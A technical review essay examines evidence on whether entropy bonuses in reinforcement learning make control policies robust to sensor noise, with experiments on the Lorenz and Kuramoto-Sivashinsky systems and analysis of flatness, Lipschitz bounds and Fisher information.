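A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but two nearly identical starting states soon lead to very different paths. The first author's doctoral thesis, *On Learning-Based Control of Dynamical Systems* (Hosseinkhan-Boucher, 2025), describes the two systems in the study.

The Lorenz system is a simple model of the unpredictability of weather. Its state is three numbers, and the controller can push each of them directly:

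dx₁/dt = 10(x₂ − x₁) + u₁

dx₂/dt = x₁(28 − x₃) − x₂ + u₂

dx₃/dt = x₁x₂ − (8/3)x₃ + u₃

Without control, the state circles one of two points and switches between them at irregular times. These points, (8.5, 8.5, 27) and (−8.5, −8.5, 27), are unstable equilibria. The state would stay at either one if nothing disturbed it, but any small disturbance grows. The origin is a third unstable equilibrium.

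The controller has to bring the state to the origin and hold it there. In slides for the conference talk *Evidence on the regularization properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2024), the test cost is the discounted sum of the squared distance from the origin at each step. The squared distance is 873 at either outer equilibrium and zero at the origin. Near the origin, an uncorrected error in the unstable direction doubles about every 0.06 time units, so the controller must keep reading its sensors and correcting.

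The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (KS) equation describes a curve v(z, t) that changes over time, such as the front of a flame:

∂v/∂t = −v ∂v/∂z − ∂²v/∂z² − ∂⁴v/∂z⁴ + control.

Here z is the position around a ring of length 22. The second derivative amplifies long waves, the fourth damps short ones, and the first term on the right passes energy between them. When the curve is almost flat, waves with one, two or three crests around the ring grow, and shorter waves die out. The controller has to flatten the curve and keep it flat. It has eight evenly spaced sensors, each measuring a weighted average of the curve nearby, and eight actuators that push on the curve.

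In both systems, the unstable dynamics amplify any wrong correction that a sensor error causes.

### Training without noise and testing with it

The researchers used only PPO, because comparisons between different algorithms are hard to interpret. They kept the default settings of Stable-Baselines3, a widely used software library, and chose five entropy coefficients, including zero. For each system, they trained ten policies independently at each coefficient, for a total of 50.

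The coefficient on the entropy bonus fell linearly from its starting value to zero over the first quarter of training. For the remaining three quarters, every agent optimised the same cost function, without the bonus.

| | Lorenz | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the simulated state | 3 | 64 |
| Sensor readings | 3 | 8 |
| Control inputs | 3 | 8 |
| Training steps | 1 million | 2 million |
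| Steps with a bonus | First 250,000 | First 500,000 |
| Test runs start near | Two equilibria | Three equilibria |
| Relative excess loss as the coefficient rises | Falls throughout | Falls, then rises again |

Training runs started near a single equilibrium, so some tests also used unfamiliar starting points. The researchers tested each policy on 200 runs and compared three levels of sensor noise.

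More noise worsened performance on both systems, as expected. Raising the entropy coefficient from zero to an intermediate value reduced the relative excess loss on both. Beyond that point, it kept falling on Lorenz but rose again on KS, most clearly at the highest coefficient. The paper presents these results as box plots and describes only their direction, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

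The paper suggests that the reversal on KS occurs because the two systems present the training algorithm with different optimisation problems. The 2024 slides give another explanation, that at the highest coefficient "we no longer solve the same objective". This fits poorly with the design, because the bonus reached zero so that every agent would have the same objective for most of training. Perhaps the agents with the largest bonus had not recovered from their very random start. The number of actuators may also matter, because a policy's entropy is the sum over its control inputs, and the same coefficient therefore rewards more total randomness with eight inputs than with three.

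The slides also include the caveat that Lorenz "does not discriminate policies", possibly because its solution is deterministic. They do not elaborate, and the remark is hard to reconcile with the steady improvement the paper reports on Lorenz.

### What an early bonus can change

The bonus is gone by the end of training, so the experiment tests whether early entropy has a lasting effect. The proofs about Gibbs policies and hidden adversaries apply to policies that are optimal for the MaxEnt objective, which the experiment doesn't test. An agent that kept its bonus throughout training might be more or less resistant to noise.

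The form of the policy narrows the possible explanations further. A neural network computes the mean action from the readings, but the width of the Gaussian is learned separately and is the same in every state. Since a Gaussian's entropy depends only on its width, so does the total entropy bonus in a run of fixed length. The bonus therefore directly encourages the agent only to widen the Gaussian, not to change its mean action or seek out states where it can act more randomly.

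A wider Gaussian can still affect the mean indirectly. An agent whose actions are very random during training may learn to leave a margin for error. It also visits more of the state space, so the network learns sensible actions for states that noisy observations might later resemble. If the benefit comes mainly from this broader experience, other ways of exploring widely could produce it too.

One more group of agents would help separate these possibilities. They would have no entropy bonus and would start with a wide Gaussian that narrows on a fixed schedule. The paper doesn't include such a group, though it says that its schedule was inspired by earlier work of Ahmed and colleagues, who set the width directly. If those agents matched the ones trained with a bonus, the entropy term itself would not be needed.

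The researchers then looked for an explanation in the trained networks. The more robust policies tended to have smaller weights and lower Fisher information, which measures how sharply a policy changes when its weights change.

### The missing noise-free costs

The paper reports the excess loss as a percentage of the noise-free cost but gives neither quantity separately. As in linear control, a higher noise-free cost can lower this percentage even if noise causes the same excess loss.

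This matters especially in a task where the controller moves the state to a target and holds it there. Without noise, most of the cost builds up before the state reaches the target. Observation noise keeps the state moving around the target, so the cost keeps growing. A controller that reaches the target quickly has a small noise-free cost, so the same added cost is a larger percentage loss.

The agents' remaining randomness could have a similar effect. The definition of excess loss averages over actions drawn from the policy, so the tests presumably sampled actions rather than using the mean. If an early bonus left some agents with a wider Gaussian at the end of training, their random actions would raise the noise-free cost and lower the percentage. The paper doesn't report the final widths or test the mean action separately.

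An earlier version of the experiment gives some reason to think that the benefit on KS was real. *Exploration Strategies in Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2023), a conference talk by the same group, describes 40 PPO policies trained on KS, ten for each of four entropy settings including zero. The cost in that version also included the energy the controller used. By the same relative measure, the policies trained without a bonus were up to three times as sensitive to sensor noise. In noise-free tests from an equilibrium that the agents had not started from in training, the policies trained with a bonus had lower costs.

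The slides don't specify whether the noise tests used those same starting points. If they did, the policies trained with a bonus had both a lower cost without noise and a smaller percentage increase, so their cost with noise, which is what an engineer cares about, was also lower. The slides also show that agents without the bonus learned faster, and they describe entropy as a trade-off between robustness and performance. The noise-free costs from the later experiment would show whether that trade-off explains its results.

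### How far the evidence goes

The design's strengths are that the groups differ only in the entropy coefficient, the disturbance affects only the sensors, and each setting has ten training runs, a reasonable number for this kind of work.

The box plots can make the evidence look more precise than it is, because they combine variation between starting states with variation between policies. With ten policies and 200 test runs each, a group has 2,000 results but only ten independent training runs. If one policy is fragile, all 200 of its results will tend to be poor. The paper gives no confidence intervals or significance tests for the differences between coefficients. The effect of the bonus on KS also changes direction within the range tested, so an engineer with a third system would not know in advance which coefficient helps.

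The plus sign in the paper's objective is evidently a misprint, because the thesis and the slides from 2023 and 2024 have a minus sign.

Hosseinkhan-Boucher's thesis reports the same experiment but adds no new data. No independent group appears to have replicated it with sensor noise. *Viability of Future Actions* also varied the temperature, using simulated hoppers, but it disturbed the agents' actions rather than their observations.

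A bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating the Robustness of SAC under Distributional Shifts in Driving Domain* (Polovina, 2025), comes closer in design. Polovina trained SAC agents to drive on a simulated four-lane road with 20 other vehicles. The agents differed only in temperature, which was fixed at values from 0.001 to 0.9 in four groups and adjusted automatically by SAC in a fifth. The tests changed the amount of traffic, and a harder set also reduced the road to two lanes and made the other drivers aggressive. These are the results with 70 other vehicles.

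| Temperature | Reward, four lanes | Reward, two lanes and aggressive drivers | Crash rate, two lanes and aggressive drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 112.2 | 85.4 | 71% |
| 0.05 | 128.9 | 116.0 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 130.4 | 117.2 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 141.5 | 139.4 | 4% |
| Automatic | 150.7 | 148.3 | 2% |

The agents with the lowest temperature lost 27 points on the harder road, while those with the highest fixed temperature lost only two. In the rewards Polovina reports, the high-temperature agents also did better in both conditions. The low-temperature agents were already behind on the four-lane road with ten other vehicles, which suggests poor exploration had kept them from learning to drive well.

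This is evidence about unfamiliar traffic, since the simulated sensors had no noise in training or testing. The evaluation averaged the actions of five trained networks at every step, so each row of the table describes one combined controller. The published standard errors therefore do not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

### Training on noisy readings and using memory

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues compare entropy settings only with one another. An engineer who expects a noisy sensor could instead add noise during training or give the controller memory. Two small studies suggest how much these alternatives can achieve, though neither includes an entropy comparison.

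In *Search for Robust Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Li trained controllers with different amounts of sensor noise on CartPole, a standard task in which a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Each controller was very simple, with only four adjustable numbers. One set of results expresses every score as a fraction of the reward a controller earned when it trained and tested without noise. At the highest test noise, controllers trained without noise earned 36% of that reward, and controllers trained at the same high noise level earned 61%. Both kinds scored the same when the test had no noise. Because all scores share one denominator, a controller can't improve its score by performing badly without noise, as it can with relative excess loss.

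*Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions* (Rodić, 2025), another bachelor's thesis from Delft, compares ordinary PPO with versions that had memory, training on noisy observations, or both. On a simulated highway, ordinary PPO's return fell from about 30 without noise to about 10 at the highest noise level, where PPO trained on noisy observations still earned more than 18.

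Memory helped only when the noise was strong. The table shows the difference in return on CartPole between PPO with memory and ordinary PPO, which earned nearly 500 without noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Advantage of PPO with memory |
|---|---|
| 0 | −229 |
| 0.1 | −248 |
| 0.2 | −259 |
| 0.3 | −63 |
| 0.4 | +121 |
| 0.5 | +132 |

With accurate sensors, the version with memory earned little more than half the return of ordinary PPO. All the agents trained for 100,000 steps, and a network with memory is harder to train, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. Rodić also calculated a robustness score by dividing each agent's average return across the noise levels by its return without noise. On CartPole, PPO with memory had the highest score of the four versions, even though ordinary PPO earned more at every noise level up to 0.3.

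## Measurements of trained networks that might explain the effect

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues tested the explanation that relative excess loss is lower because random actions during training lead the algorithm to weights that can change slightly without much effect on performance. A network with such weights would also change its actions only slightly when its sensor readings change, so noise would reduce its performance less. Their measurements fit this explanation, but one of the two main measurements can improve merely because the policy's actions are more random.

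### Layer norms and Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a policy's mean action μ is the smallest number C for which

|μ(y) − μ(y′)| ≤ C |y − y′| for all readings y and y′.

A sensor error of size d can therefore move the mean action by at most Cd. For the linear corridor controller, C is the feedback gain K.

A neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function to each resulting number, and repeats this layer by layer. The norm of a matrix, ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The usual functions between layers, such as tanh, never push two numbers further apart. Two readings a distance d apart are thus at most ‖A₁‖d apart after the first layer and ‖A₂‖‖A₁‖d apart after the second, and so on. Hence

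C ≤ ‖A₁‖ × ‖A₂‖ × … , with one factor for each layer.

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) note in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* that the exact constant is very hard to compute for a large network. The product of norms is easy to compute but often much too high. Suppose the first layer triples one signal and leaves another unchanged, and the second layer does the reverse. The product is 9, but the network triples each signal, so C is 3. A smaller product therefore lowers the upper bound on a policy's sensitivity but doesn't prove that the sensitivity itself has fallen.

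### What entropy does to the optimisation landscape

Training searches for weights that give a high return. The return can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights. Small changes to the weights hardly lower the return at a flat peak but lower it a lot at a sharp one. Most of the literature concerns errors, which training minimises, so it uses the term "flat minima" instead. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways to measure flatness: the size of the region around the minimum where the error stays nearly constant, the curvature at the minimum (from the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian), and the largest rise in error within a fixed distance of the minimum.

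Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) found that entropy smooths this landscape (*Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*). From the same starting point, they moved the weights a short distance in a random direction and then the same distance in the opposite direction, recording the change in return each time. The difference between the two changes gives the slope in that direction, and their sum gives the curvature. They also plotted the return along straight lines between pairs of solutions.

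The first task was a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a poorer one in another. Training used the exact gradient, so sampling error could not affect it. About 25% of starting weights still led to the poorer reward, but none did when training included an entropy bonus that faded over time. The poorer solution lay in a very flat region. A nearly deterministic policy of this type barely changes when its weights change, so flatness can also mean that training is stuck.

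Ahmed and colleagues then trained simulated walking robots with Gaussian policies, setting the width directly instead of using an entropy bonus, and evaluated them using the mean action. On the Hopper and Walker tasks, wider policies reached final returns two to eight times those of policies with a width of 0.1. The best learning rate was ten times higher at a width of 1 than at 0.1, which suggests that the curvature varied less during training with the wider policy. On HalfCheetah, the width had little effect on either the landscape or the final return. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues cite this work as showing that entropy favours flat minima in reinforcement learning, but Ahmed and colleagues stress that the effect depends on the task, and they did not test sensor noise.

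Part of the smoothing comes from averaging the return over many actions, which a wide Gaussian policy does. This makes the return landscape flatter around the same weights, but the effect is lost when the robot is deployed with its mean action. At one Hopper solution, 84% of directions curved detectably downwards when the robot used its mean action, and almost none did when the Gaussian had a width of 1.

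*Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) cites a 2020 study of how random actions affect the curvature of SAC's landscape and a 2022 study in which methods with flatter reward surfaces tended to be more robust. *Robust Policy Gradient Optimization through Parameter Perturbation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes smoothing the landscape by perturbing the weights during updates, as an alternative to an entropy bonus.

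### From flat returns to robust actions

Lee and Yoon tried to prove that flatness makes a policy robust to errors in its actions. For a Gaussian policy of fixed width, a small change e in the weights moves the mean action by about Je, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the mean action with respect to the weights. If no weight change smaller than E affects the return, the action shifts those changes produce don't affect it either. These shifts are no larger than about ‖J‖E. They conclude that the policy tolerates any action error up to some size Δ, where Δ is at most ‖J‖E plus a small correction.

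This inequality sets an upper limit on the tolerance, so it doesn't guarantee any tolerance. The proof covers only action errors that some change in the weights could produce. Suppose a robot's policy has one weight, which sets the speed of both wheels, and the robot earns reward for driving straight. Changing the weight changes both speeds equally, so the reward is flat with respect to the weight. But a small error in one wheel's speed turns the robot and lowers the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts the same proposition to language models and keeps the inequality in this direction.

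The experiments are more convincing than the proof. Lee and Yoon combined PPO with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which optimises directly for flat solutions. At each update, SAM shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that most harms the objective, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Adding SAM reduced the largest curvature from 15,193 to 276 on HalfCheetah and from 131 to 81 on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, action noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 reduced the return from 4,758 to 1,469 for ordinary PPO and from 6,523 to 4,949 for PPO with SAM.

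Lee and Yoon also varied body mass, friction and the rewards during training, but not the observations. In an appendix, they repeat the mass and friction tests with another algorithm, TRPO. The figures there for ordinary TRPO are identical to those for ordinary PPO in the main results, presumably because of a copying error, so they add no independent support.

### Why flatness in the weights is not smoothness in the readings

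Flatness describes the effect of changing a network's weights while the sensor reading y stays fixed, but sensor noise changes y itself. The two kinds of change are related through the first layer, because the rest of the network receives y only through the product A₁y. A sensor error δ changes this product by A₁δ, and a suitable change to A₁ would have the same effect. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) uses equivalences of this kind to translate between changes in inputs and changes in weights.

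Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, derive an inequality from the same structure. If f is the network's output, then

‖∂f/∂y‖ ≤ (‖A₁‖ / ‖y‖) × ‖∂f/∂A₁‖.

A network whose output responds weakly to its first-layer weights therefore also responds weakly to its input, provided ‖A₁‖ isn't large and the reading isn't close to zero. Most networks also add an adjustable constant, or bias, in each layer. Including the derivatives for these biases replaces ‖y‖ with √(‖y‖² + 1), which is never below one. The second condition is then unnecessary, so the argument also covers a controller that holds a system at the origin.

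Ma and Ying found a strong correlation between sensitivity to weights and sensitivity to inputs in image classifiers. To connect this with flatness, they assume a squared-error loss and a network that fits every training example exactly. The sum of the loss Hessian's eigenvalues then equals the average squared gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Reinforcement learning has no correct answers to fit, and the Hessian of the expected return has a more complicated formula. A change in the weights also shifts the actions in all states together, whereas fresh sensor noise shifts the action differently at each step.

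Even in image classification, flatness is an unreliable sign of robustness. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) warns that the flatness of the ordinary loss can't be expected to correlate with resistance to attacks on the input. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* that flatness implies local but not global robustness. They found that successful attacks often lead to large flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

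*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that the published local guarantee can fail too, with a counterexample in which the loss rises by more than 210 times the supposed limit. At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of the individual examples average to zero, but each can still be large. The guarantee leaves out these individual gradients.

Dinh and colleagues raise the more basic objection that curvature can change even when a network's outputs don't. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. In such a network, multiplying the first layer's weights by a positive number c and dividing the second layer's by c leaves every output unchanged. But it divides the curvature with respect to the first layer's weights by c² and multiplies the curvature with respect to the second layer's by c².

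For example, a two-layer network might have one weight in each layer, both equal to 1, and an input of 1. The squared gradients of the output with respect to the two weights then add up to 2. Rescaling with c = 10 changes the weights to 10 and 0.1, and the total to 100.01. By this measure the network is about 50 times as sharp, but it computes the same action as before for every reading. The product of the layer norms stays at 1.

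Networks trained in the same way may seldom differ by such extreme rescaling, so flatness can still be informative within one experiment. It is harder to interpret as a training target because, as Opazo shows, penalising one common measure of flatness can push two classifiers with identical predictions in different directions. Dinh and colleagues add that a network's sensitivity to its inputs depends on the units of those inputs. This matters less for sensor noise, because switching from centimetres to metres rescales the noise as well.

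### Layer norms in the 50 policies

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues calculated the product of layer norms for all 50 of their PPO policies, using four definitions of the norm. On the Lorenz system, the product tended to fall as the starting entropy coefficient rose. On KS, it fell at first and then rose again, most clearly at the highest coefficient. On each system, the relative excess loss followed the same pattern as the product.

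The reversal on KS is the most persuasive part of this evidence. Many properties of a network might fall as the entropy coefficient rises and so match the Lorenz results by chance, but fewer would also start rising at the setting where robustness gets worse.

Still, the match is between groups of policies, with five groups for each system. Anything else that the highest coefficient disrupted on KS, such as how well the agents learned the task, could produce the same pattern. A better test would check whether, among the ten policies that share a coefficient, those with smaller norms lose less performance to noise. The paper doesn't report this comparison or any correlation coefficients.

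The paper also doesn't directly measure how sensitive the policies are to changes in their readings. The researchers could easily do this by recording readings from a run, adding noise to them, and measuring how far each policy's mean action moves. Controllers that correct too weakly might also have small norms. Noise-free costs, which the paper doesn't report, would help show whether that is the case here.

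### What the Fisher information measures

The other main measurement is the Fisher information, which describes how sharply the policy's action probabilities change when its weights change. It is a matrix, and the researchers used its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries:

trace = E[ ‖∇ log π(u|x)‖² ],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights of the mean-action network, and the average is over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes.

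On Lorenz, the policies with the largest entropy coefficient were the most robust and had lower traces than the others. On KS, policies trained with no entropy bonus or with the largest one had extremely high traces in some states, while the traces for intermediate bonuses were more concentrated. The researchers suggest that the trace may reflect the flatness of the objective, since related second derivatives appear in the Hessian of the expected cost. But the Hessian weights those terms by cost and includes others, so the trace and the objective's flatness need not match.

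For a Gaussian policy, the trace has a simple form. With one action, mean μ(x) and fixed width w,

log π(u|x) = −(u − μ(x))² / (2w²) + constant.

The gradient with respect to the weights is

∇ log π(u|x) = (u − μ(x)) ∇μ(x) / w².

Squaring this gives (u − μ(x))² ‖∇μ(x)‖² / w⁴. The average of (u − μ(x))² over the policy's actions is w², so

trace = E[ ‖∇μ(x)‖² ] / w².

With several actions, each contributes a term of this form with its own width.

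Doubling the width cuts the trace to a quarter over any fixed set of states, even if the mean-action network stays the same. It also raises the policy entropy by 0.69 per action. An early bonus may have left some policies wider, which would lower their traces even if their networks were no smoother, but readers cannot check this without the final widths. Multiplying each action's term in the trace by its squared width would remove the effect of width.

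The width of the action distribution could alone explain the reversal on KS only if agents trained with the largest bonus ended up with narrower distributions than those trained with a moderate one. That would be surprising, but it is possible because the bonus had been zero for three quarters of training. The layer norms don't depend on this width, because they depend only on the mean-action network.

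An appendix to the paper reports how much the policy changed between successive updates, measured by relative entropy. On KS, the changes were largest with no bonus and with the largest bonus, again matching the pattern in robustness. But the relative entropy between two Gaussians of the same width w is the squared distance between their means divided by 2w², so this measurement, too, is larger for narrower policies even when the means move the same distance.

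Even when two policies have equal widths, the one with the lower trace is not necessarily less sensitive. In the linear corridor problem, the mean action is −Kx and the only weight is K, so the trace is E[x²]/w². For a fixed width w, it depends only on how far the robot strays from the centre line. A robot with a gain of 0.5 strays more than one with the standard gain of 0.618, so its trace is 14% higher, but sensor noise adds a third less to its cost.

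### Imposing smoothness without entropy

Measurements like these cannot establish that smoothness causes the robustness. A direct test would train agents with and without an entropy bonus, and with and without a fixed limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, in all four combinations. If the bonus works by making networks smoother, the limit alone should reduce the drop in performance caused by noise, and adding the bonus to equally smooth networks should make little further difference. The test would also need to record noise-free performance, because a controller whose output doesn't depend on its sensors is perfectly smooth and unaffected by observation noise, but may perform poorly.

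A policy can be smooth without losing much return when the task itself is smooth. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) proves that if rewards and dynamics change gradually with the state, then for any chosen margin, some policy comes within that margin of the best return and has a steepness at most proportional to one over the margin.

Several methods therefore train for smoothness directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (2020) adds a penalty when the policy acts differently in neighbouring states, partly to protect it from errors in measuring the state. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) instead builds a limit on the policy's steepness into the network's architecture. According to *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka,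 2026), researchers moved from global to local limits on steepness because global limits left networks too little freedom, but the original local method smoothed too weakly. The paper's revised penalty gave a four-legged robot smooth, energy-efficient motion that coped with sudden changes in its target speed.

Barbara and colleagues ran the experiment closest to half of the four-group test, comparing PPO policies trained with different Lipschitz limits to unconstrained networks. Their first task was to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. The best policy for an undisturbed pendulum switches abruptly between full torque in opposite directions, so a small reading error can reverse the action. A limit of 4 smoothed these switches and barely changed the reward on the undisturbed pendulum, from −153 to −157. The constrained policy kept the pendulum upright despite a delay of 0.1 seconds or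 a small worst-case error in its readings, while the unconstrained policy failed in both cases. A limit of 3 was too strict and harmed performance.

The second task was the video game Pong with random noise in the observed images. Unconstrained networks lost to the computer opponent at very low noise levels. A network with a limit of 10 lost only when the noise would have made the game hard for a person. Again, too low a limit hurt performance, though the networks with a limit of 5 may not have finished training.

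How the limit was imposed also mattered. Spectral normalisation fixes the norm of each layer and so directly controls the product of the norms. With a limit of 20 or less, it never produced a winning Pong policy. The Sandwich layer, a newer design, limits the sensitivity of the whole network but allows the product of the layer norms to exceed that limit. Policies that used it gained robustness without losing performance on clean images. A policy can therefore be smooth without the small layer norms that Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues measured.

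The Pong results show that a smoother network can protect an agent from random observation noise. Barbara and colleagues varied the network's smoothness but not the entropy bonus, so their experiments don't show whether entropy makes networks smoother.

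## Comparisons of trained agents under noisy or manipulated sensors

Most experiments on noisy sensors compare whole algorithms instead of entropy settings. Researchers train SAC, PPO and other agents on the same simulated robot, add errors to the sensor readings, and measure how much reward each agent keeps. SAC, which has the entropy bonus built into its objective, often does poorly. On one simulated four-legged robot, random noise reduced SAC's reward by 85% and PPO's by 1%. SAC differs from PPO in many other ways, so the bonus may have had little to do with this gap.

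### What a fair comparison needs

A test of entropy's effect should vary only the temperature. SAC and PPO also differ in how they estimate values, in whether they reuse old experience, and usually in whether the Gaussian's width varies with the state. TD3 is closer to SAC because it also has two critics and a store of experience, but its policy is deterministic. TD3 also adds small random errors to the actions used to train its critics. This smooths the Q-values, so a gap between SAC and TD3 could come from the smoothing.

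An agent trained with SAC may not act very randomly. The usual entropy target is −1 for each action dimension. A Gaussian with standard deviation w has entropy ½ log(2πe w²), which equals −1 when w is about 0.09, while actions range from −1 to 1. Eysenbach and Levine expect protection only at fairly large entropy coefficients, so standard SAC is arguably a weak test of their theory.

Researchers should also match the agents' noise-free performance or report both scores, and state whether each agent sampled its actions or took the mean.

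Each sensor needs noise scaled to its readings. Suppose the corridor robot records its offset in metres and its heading in degrees, and the offset usually stays within 0.1 of zero and the heading within 10. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on both readings makes the offset almost useless and hardly affects the heading. If the robot recorded its offset in centimetres, the same noise would hardly affect that either. One remedy is to give sensor i noise of size c × sᵢ, where sᵢ is how much that reading normally varies and c is the same for every sensor. The values of sᵢ should be the same for all agents, because otherwise an agent that moves more would be tested with more noise. Basing the noise on measured errors from the real sensors is better still.

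### Noise on a sensor the robot does not need

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, compared learned controllers with one that ignores its observations. In this open-loop controller, each joint follows a wave fixed in advance,

q(t) = a sin(θ(t) + φ) + b,

where θ advances at one speed while the leg swings and at another while it pushes. (A low-level motor controller still uses the joint positions to follow the wave, and the researchers count it as part of the robot.)

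They trained every agent for a million steps and repeated the training ten times. DDPG, TD3's predecessor, has a deterministic policy and no entropy bonus. ARS searches at random for a good linear policy. These are the average scores with accurate sensors.

| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 |
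| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 |

PPO's scores on Hopper and Walker2d are identical, as are their standard errors, so one of them is probably a copying error.

The researchers then added Gaussian noise to a single position reading. SAC's performance fell rapidly as the noise grew, and it also fell when the sensor was stuck at zero or at a large constant value. The other learned controllers got worse too, though PPO and ARS declined the least, and the open-loop controller was unaffected.

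PPO may have looked robust partly because its score had less room to fall. Without noise, it scored a sixth as much as SAC on HalfCheetah. The paper plots the noisy scores relative to the open-loop controller's but doesn't list them, so it is hard to tell how much of PPO's apparent robustness came from its low starting score. DDPG was not among the more robust agents either, even though it has no entropy bonus.

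In a further test, Raffin and colleagues trained SAC with noise of standard deviation 0.2 on the same sensor. The agent learned to ignore that reading, which the robots had never needed, and noise then did little harm to its performance.

A version of the corridor problem shows why an entropy bonus would not have prevented this. Give the robot two accurate position sensors, y₁ and y₂, and let its mean action be

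u = −K(c y₁ + (1 − c) y₂).

During clean training the two readings always agree, so every value of c gives the same actions, reward and entropy, and therefore the same MaxEnt objective. If the first sensor later develops noise of variance σ², the average cost in the linear example rises by c²σ², which is zero at c = 0, σ² at c = 1 and 9σ² at c = 3. Training with the noise present favors c = 0.

Raffin and colleagues also moved two controllers from simulation to a real four-legged robot. SAC's speed dropped from 0.81 to 0.04 metres per second, and the open-loop controller's from 0.55 to 0.36. The real robot differed from the simulation in more than its sensors, so this isn't a test of observation noise. But the SAC policy issued rapidly changing commands, which counts against the idea that MaxEnt training reliably produces smooth policies.

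### Five kinds of sensor error on a cart-pole

*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) compares four agents trained, without disturbances from the environment, to balance a pole on a moving cart. The agents were PPO, SAC, RARL and RAP. RARL and RAP trained against simulated adversaries that pushed the pole or disturbed the actions but did not disturb the sensors. After training, the researchers disturbed the observations, actions or dynamics.

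| Error added to the readings | Result |
|---|---|
| White noise (fresh at every step) | Small differences between agents, with PPO best at high noise |
| Step (a lasting offset) | PPO best overall. SAC slightly better at small offsets, then quick to fail |
| Impulse (two time steps long) | Little effect on any agent, even when very large |
| Sawtooth wave | All scores fell quickly to zero |
| Triangle wave | All scores fell to zero even sooner |

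The kind of error mattered more than the algorithm. Errors that change at each step partly cancel as the cart moves, but a lasting error in the pole's angle makes the controller repeatedly push the wrong way. SAC had no clear advantage against any of the five.

The test is limited because each agent started from the same position in every run. The four readings also have different units (metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second), so a single noise level is a different size of disturbance for each.

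In the supplement, training PPO on many different pole lengths, pole masses and cart masses reduced its mean error under combined observation and action noise from 2.53 to between 0.35 and 0.63, depending on the range of variation. Ordinary PPO's error has a spread of 5.96, more than twice its mean, so a few bad failures may account for much of the gap. Still, the result suggests that varied training can help with sensor noise even when it doesn't include that noise or a larger entropy bonus.

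### Training on noisy readings

Training with observation noise is an obvious remedy, but the results conflict. When Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP with observation noise, the scores fell to nearly zero, even in tests with little noise. They checked whether longer training would help, but only for noise in the dynamics. In Li's and Rodić's experiments, controllers trained on noisy readings did better under strong noise than those trained on clean ones.

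Noise during training can stop an agent from learning the task at all, which is a different problem from noise that appears only after training. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) describe the first as a problem of learning robustness. They trained SAC with noisy observations on three simulated robots. Even mild noise badly impaired it on the two harder tasks, a running quadruped and a walking humanoid.

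They suspected a loss of plasticity, meaning that a network becomes less able to learn from new data. To measure it, they gave the network a set of randomly altered targets, trained it for a fixed number of steps and calculated

plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before.

Reinitialising the networks every 200,000 steps improved the final scores on the harder tasks, and the relative advantage grew with the noise. But at the highest noise level on the humanoid, SAC with resets did about as badly as SAC without them. In the most difficult settings, the main failure was runaway growth in the estimated Q-values.

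Bordne and Biedenkapp say their results confirm that noise does more harm during training than at test time. Their supporting comparison shows SAC getting worse as training noise increases, but it doesn't include SAC trained without noise and tested at the same noise levels, which the claim requires.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021) had earlier found that the critic matters a great deal, in *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*. They compared SAC with a version whose critic predicts the whole distribution of possible returns instead of the average, training both on readings that an adversary had altered. The table shows each agent's final return as a percentage of the same algorithm's return after clean training.

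| Task | Largest allowed error | Ordinary SAC | Distributional SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.02 | About 0% | 74.0% |
| Ant | 0.1 | About 0% | 20.5% |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.03 | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.1 | 81.7% | 87.1% |

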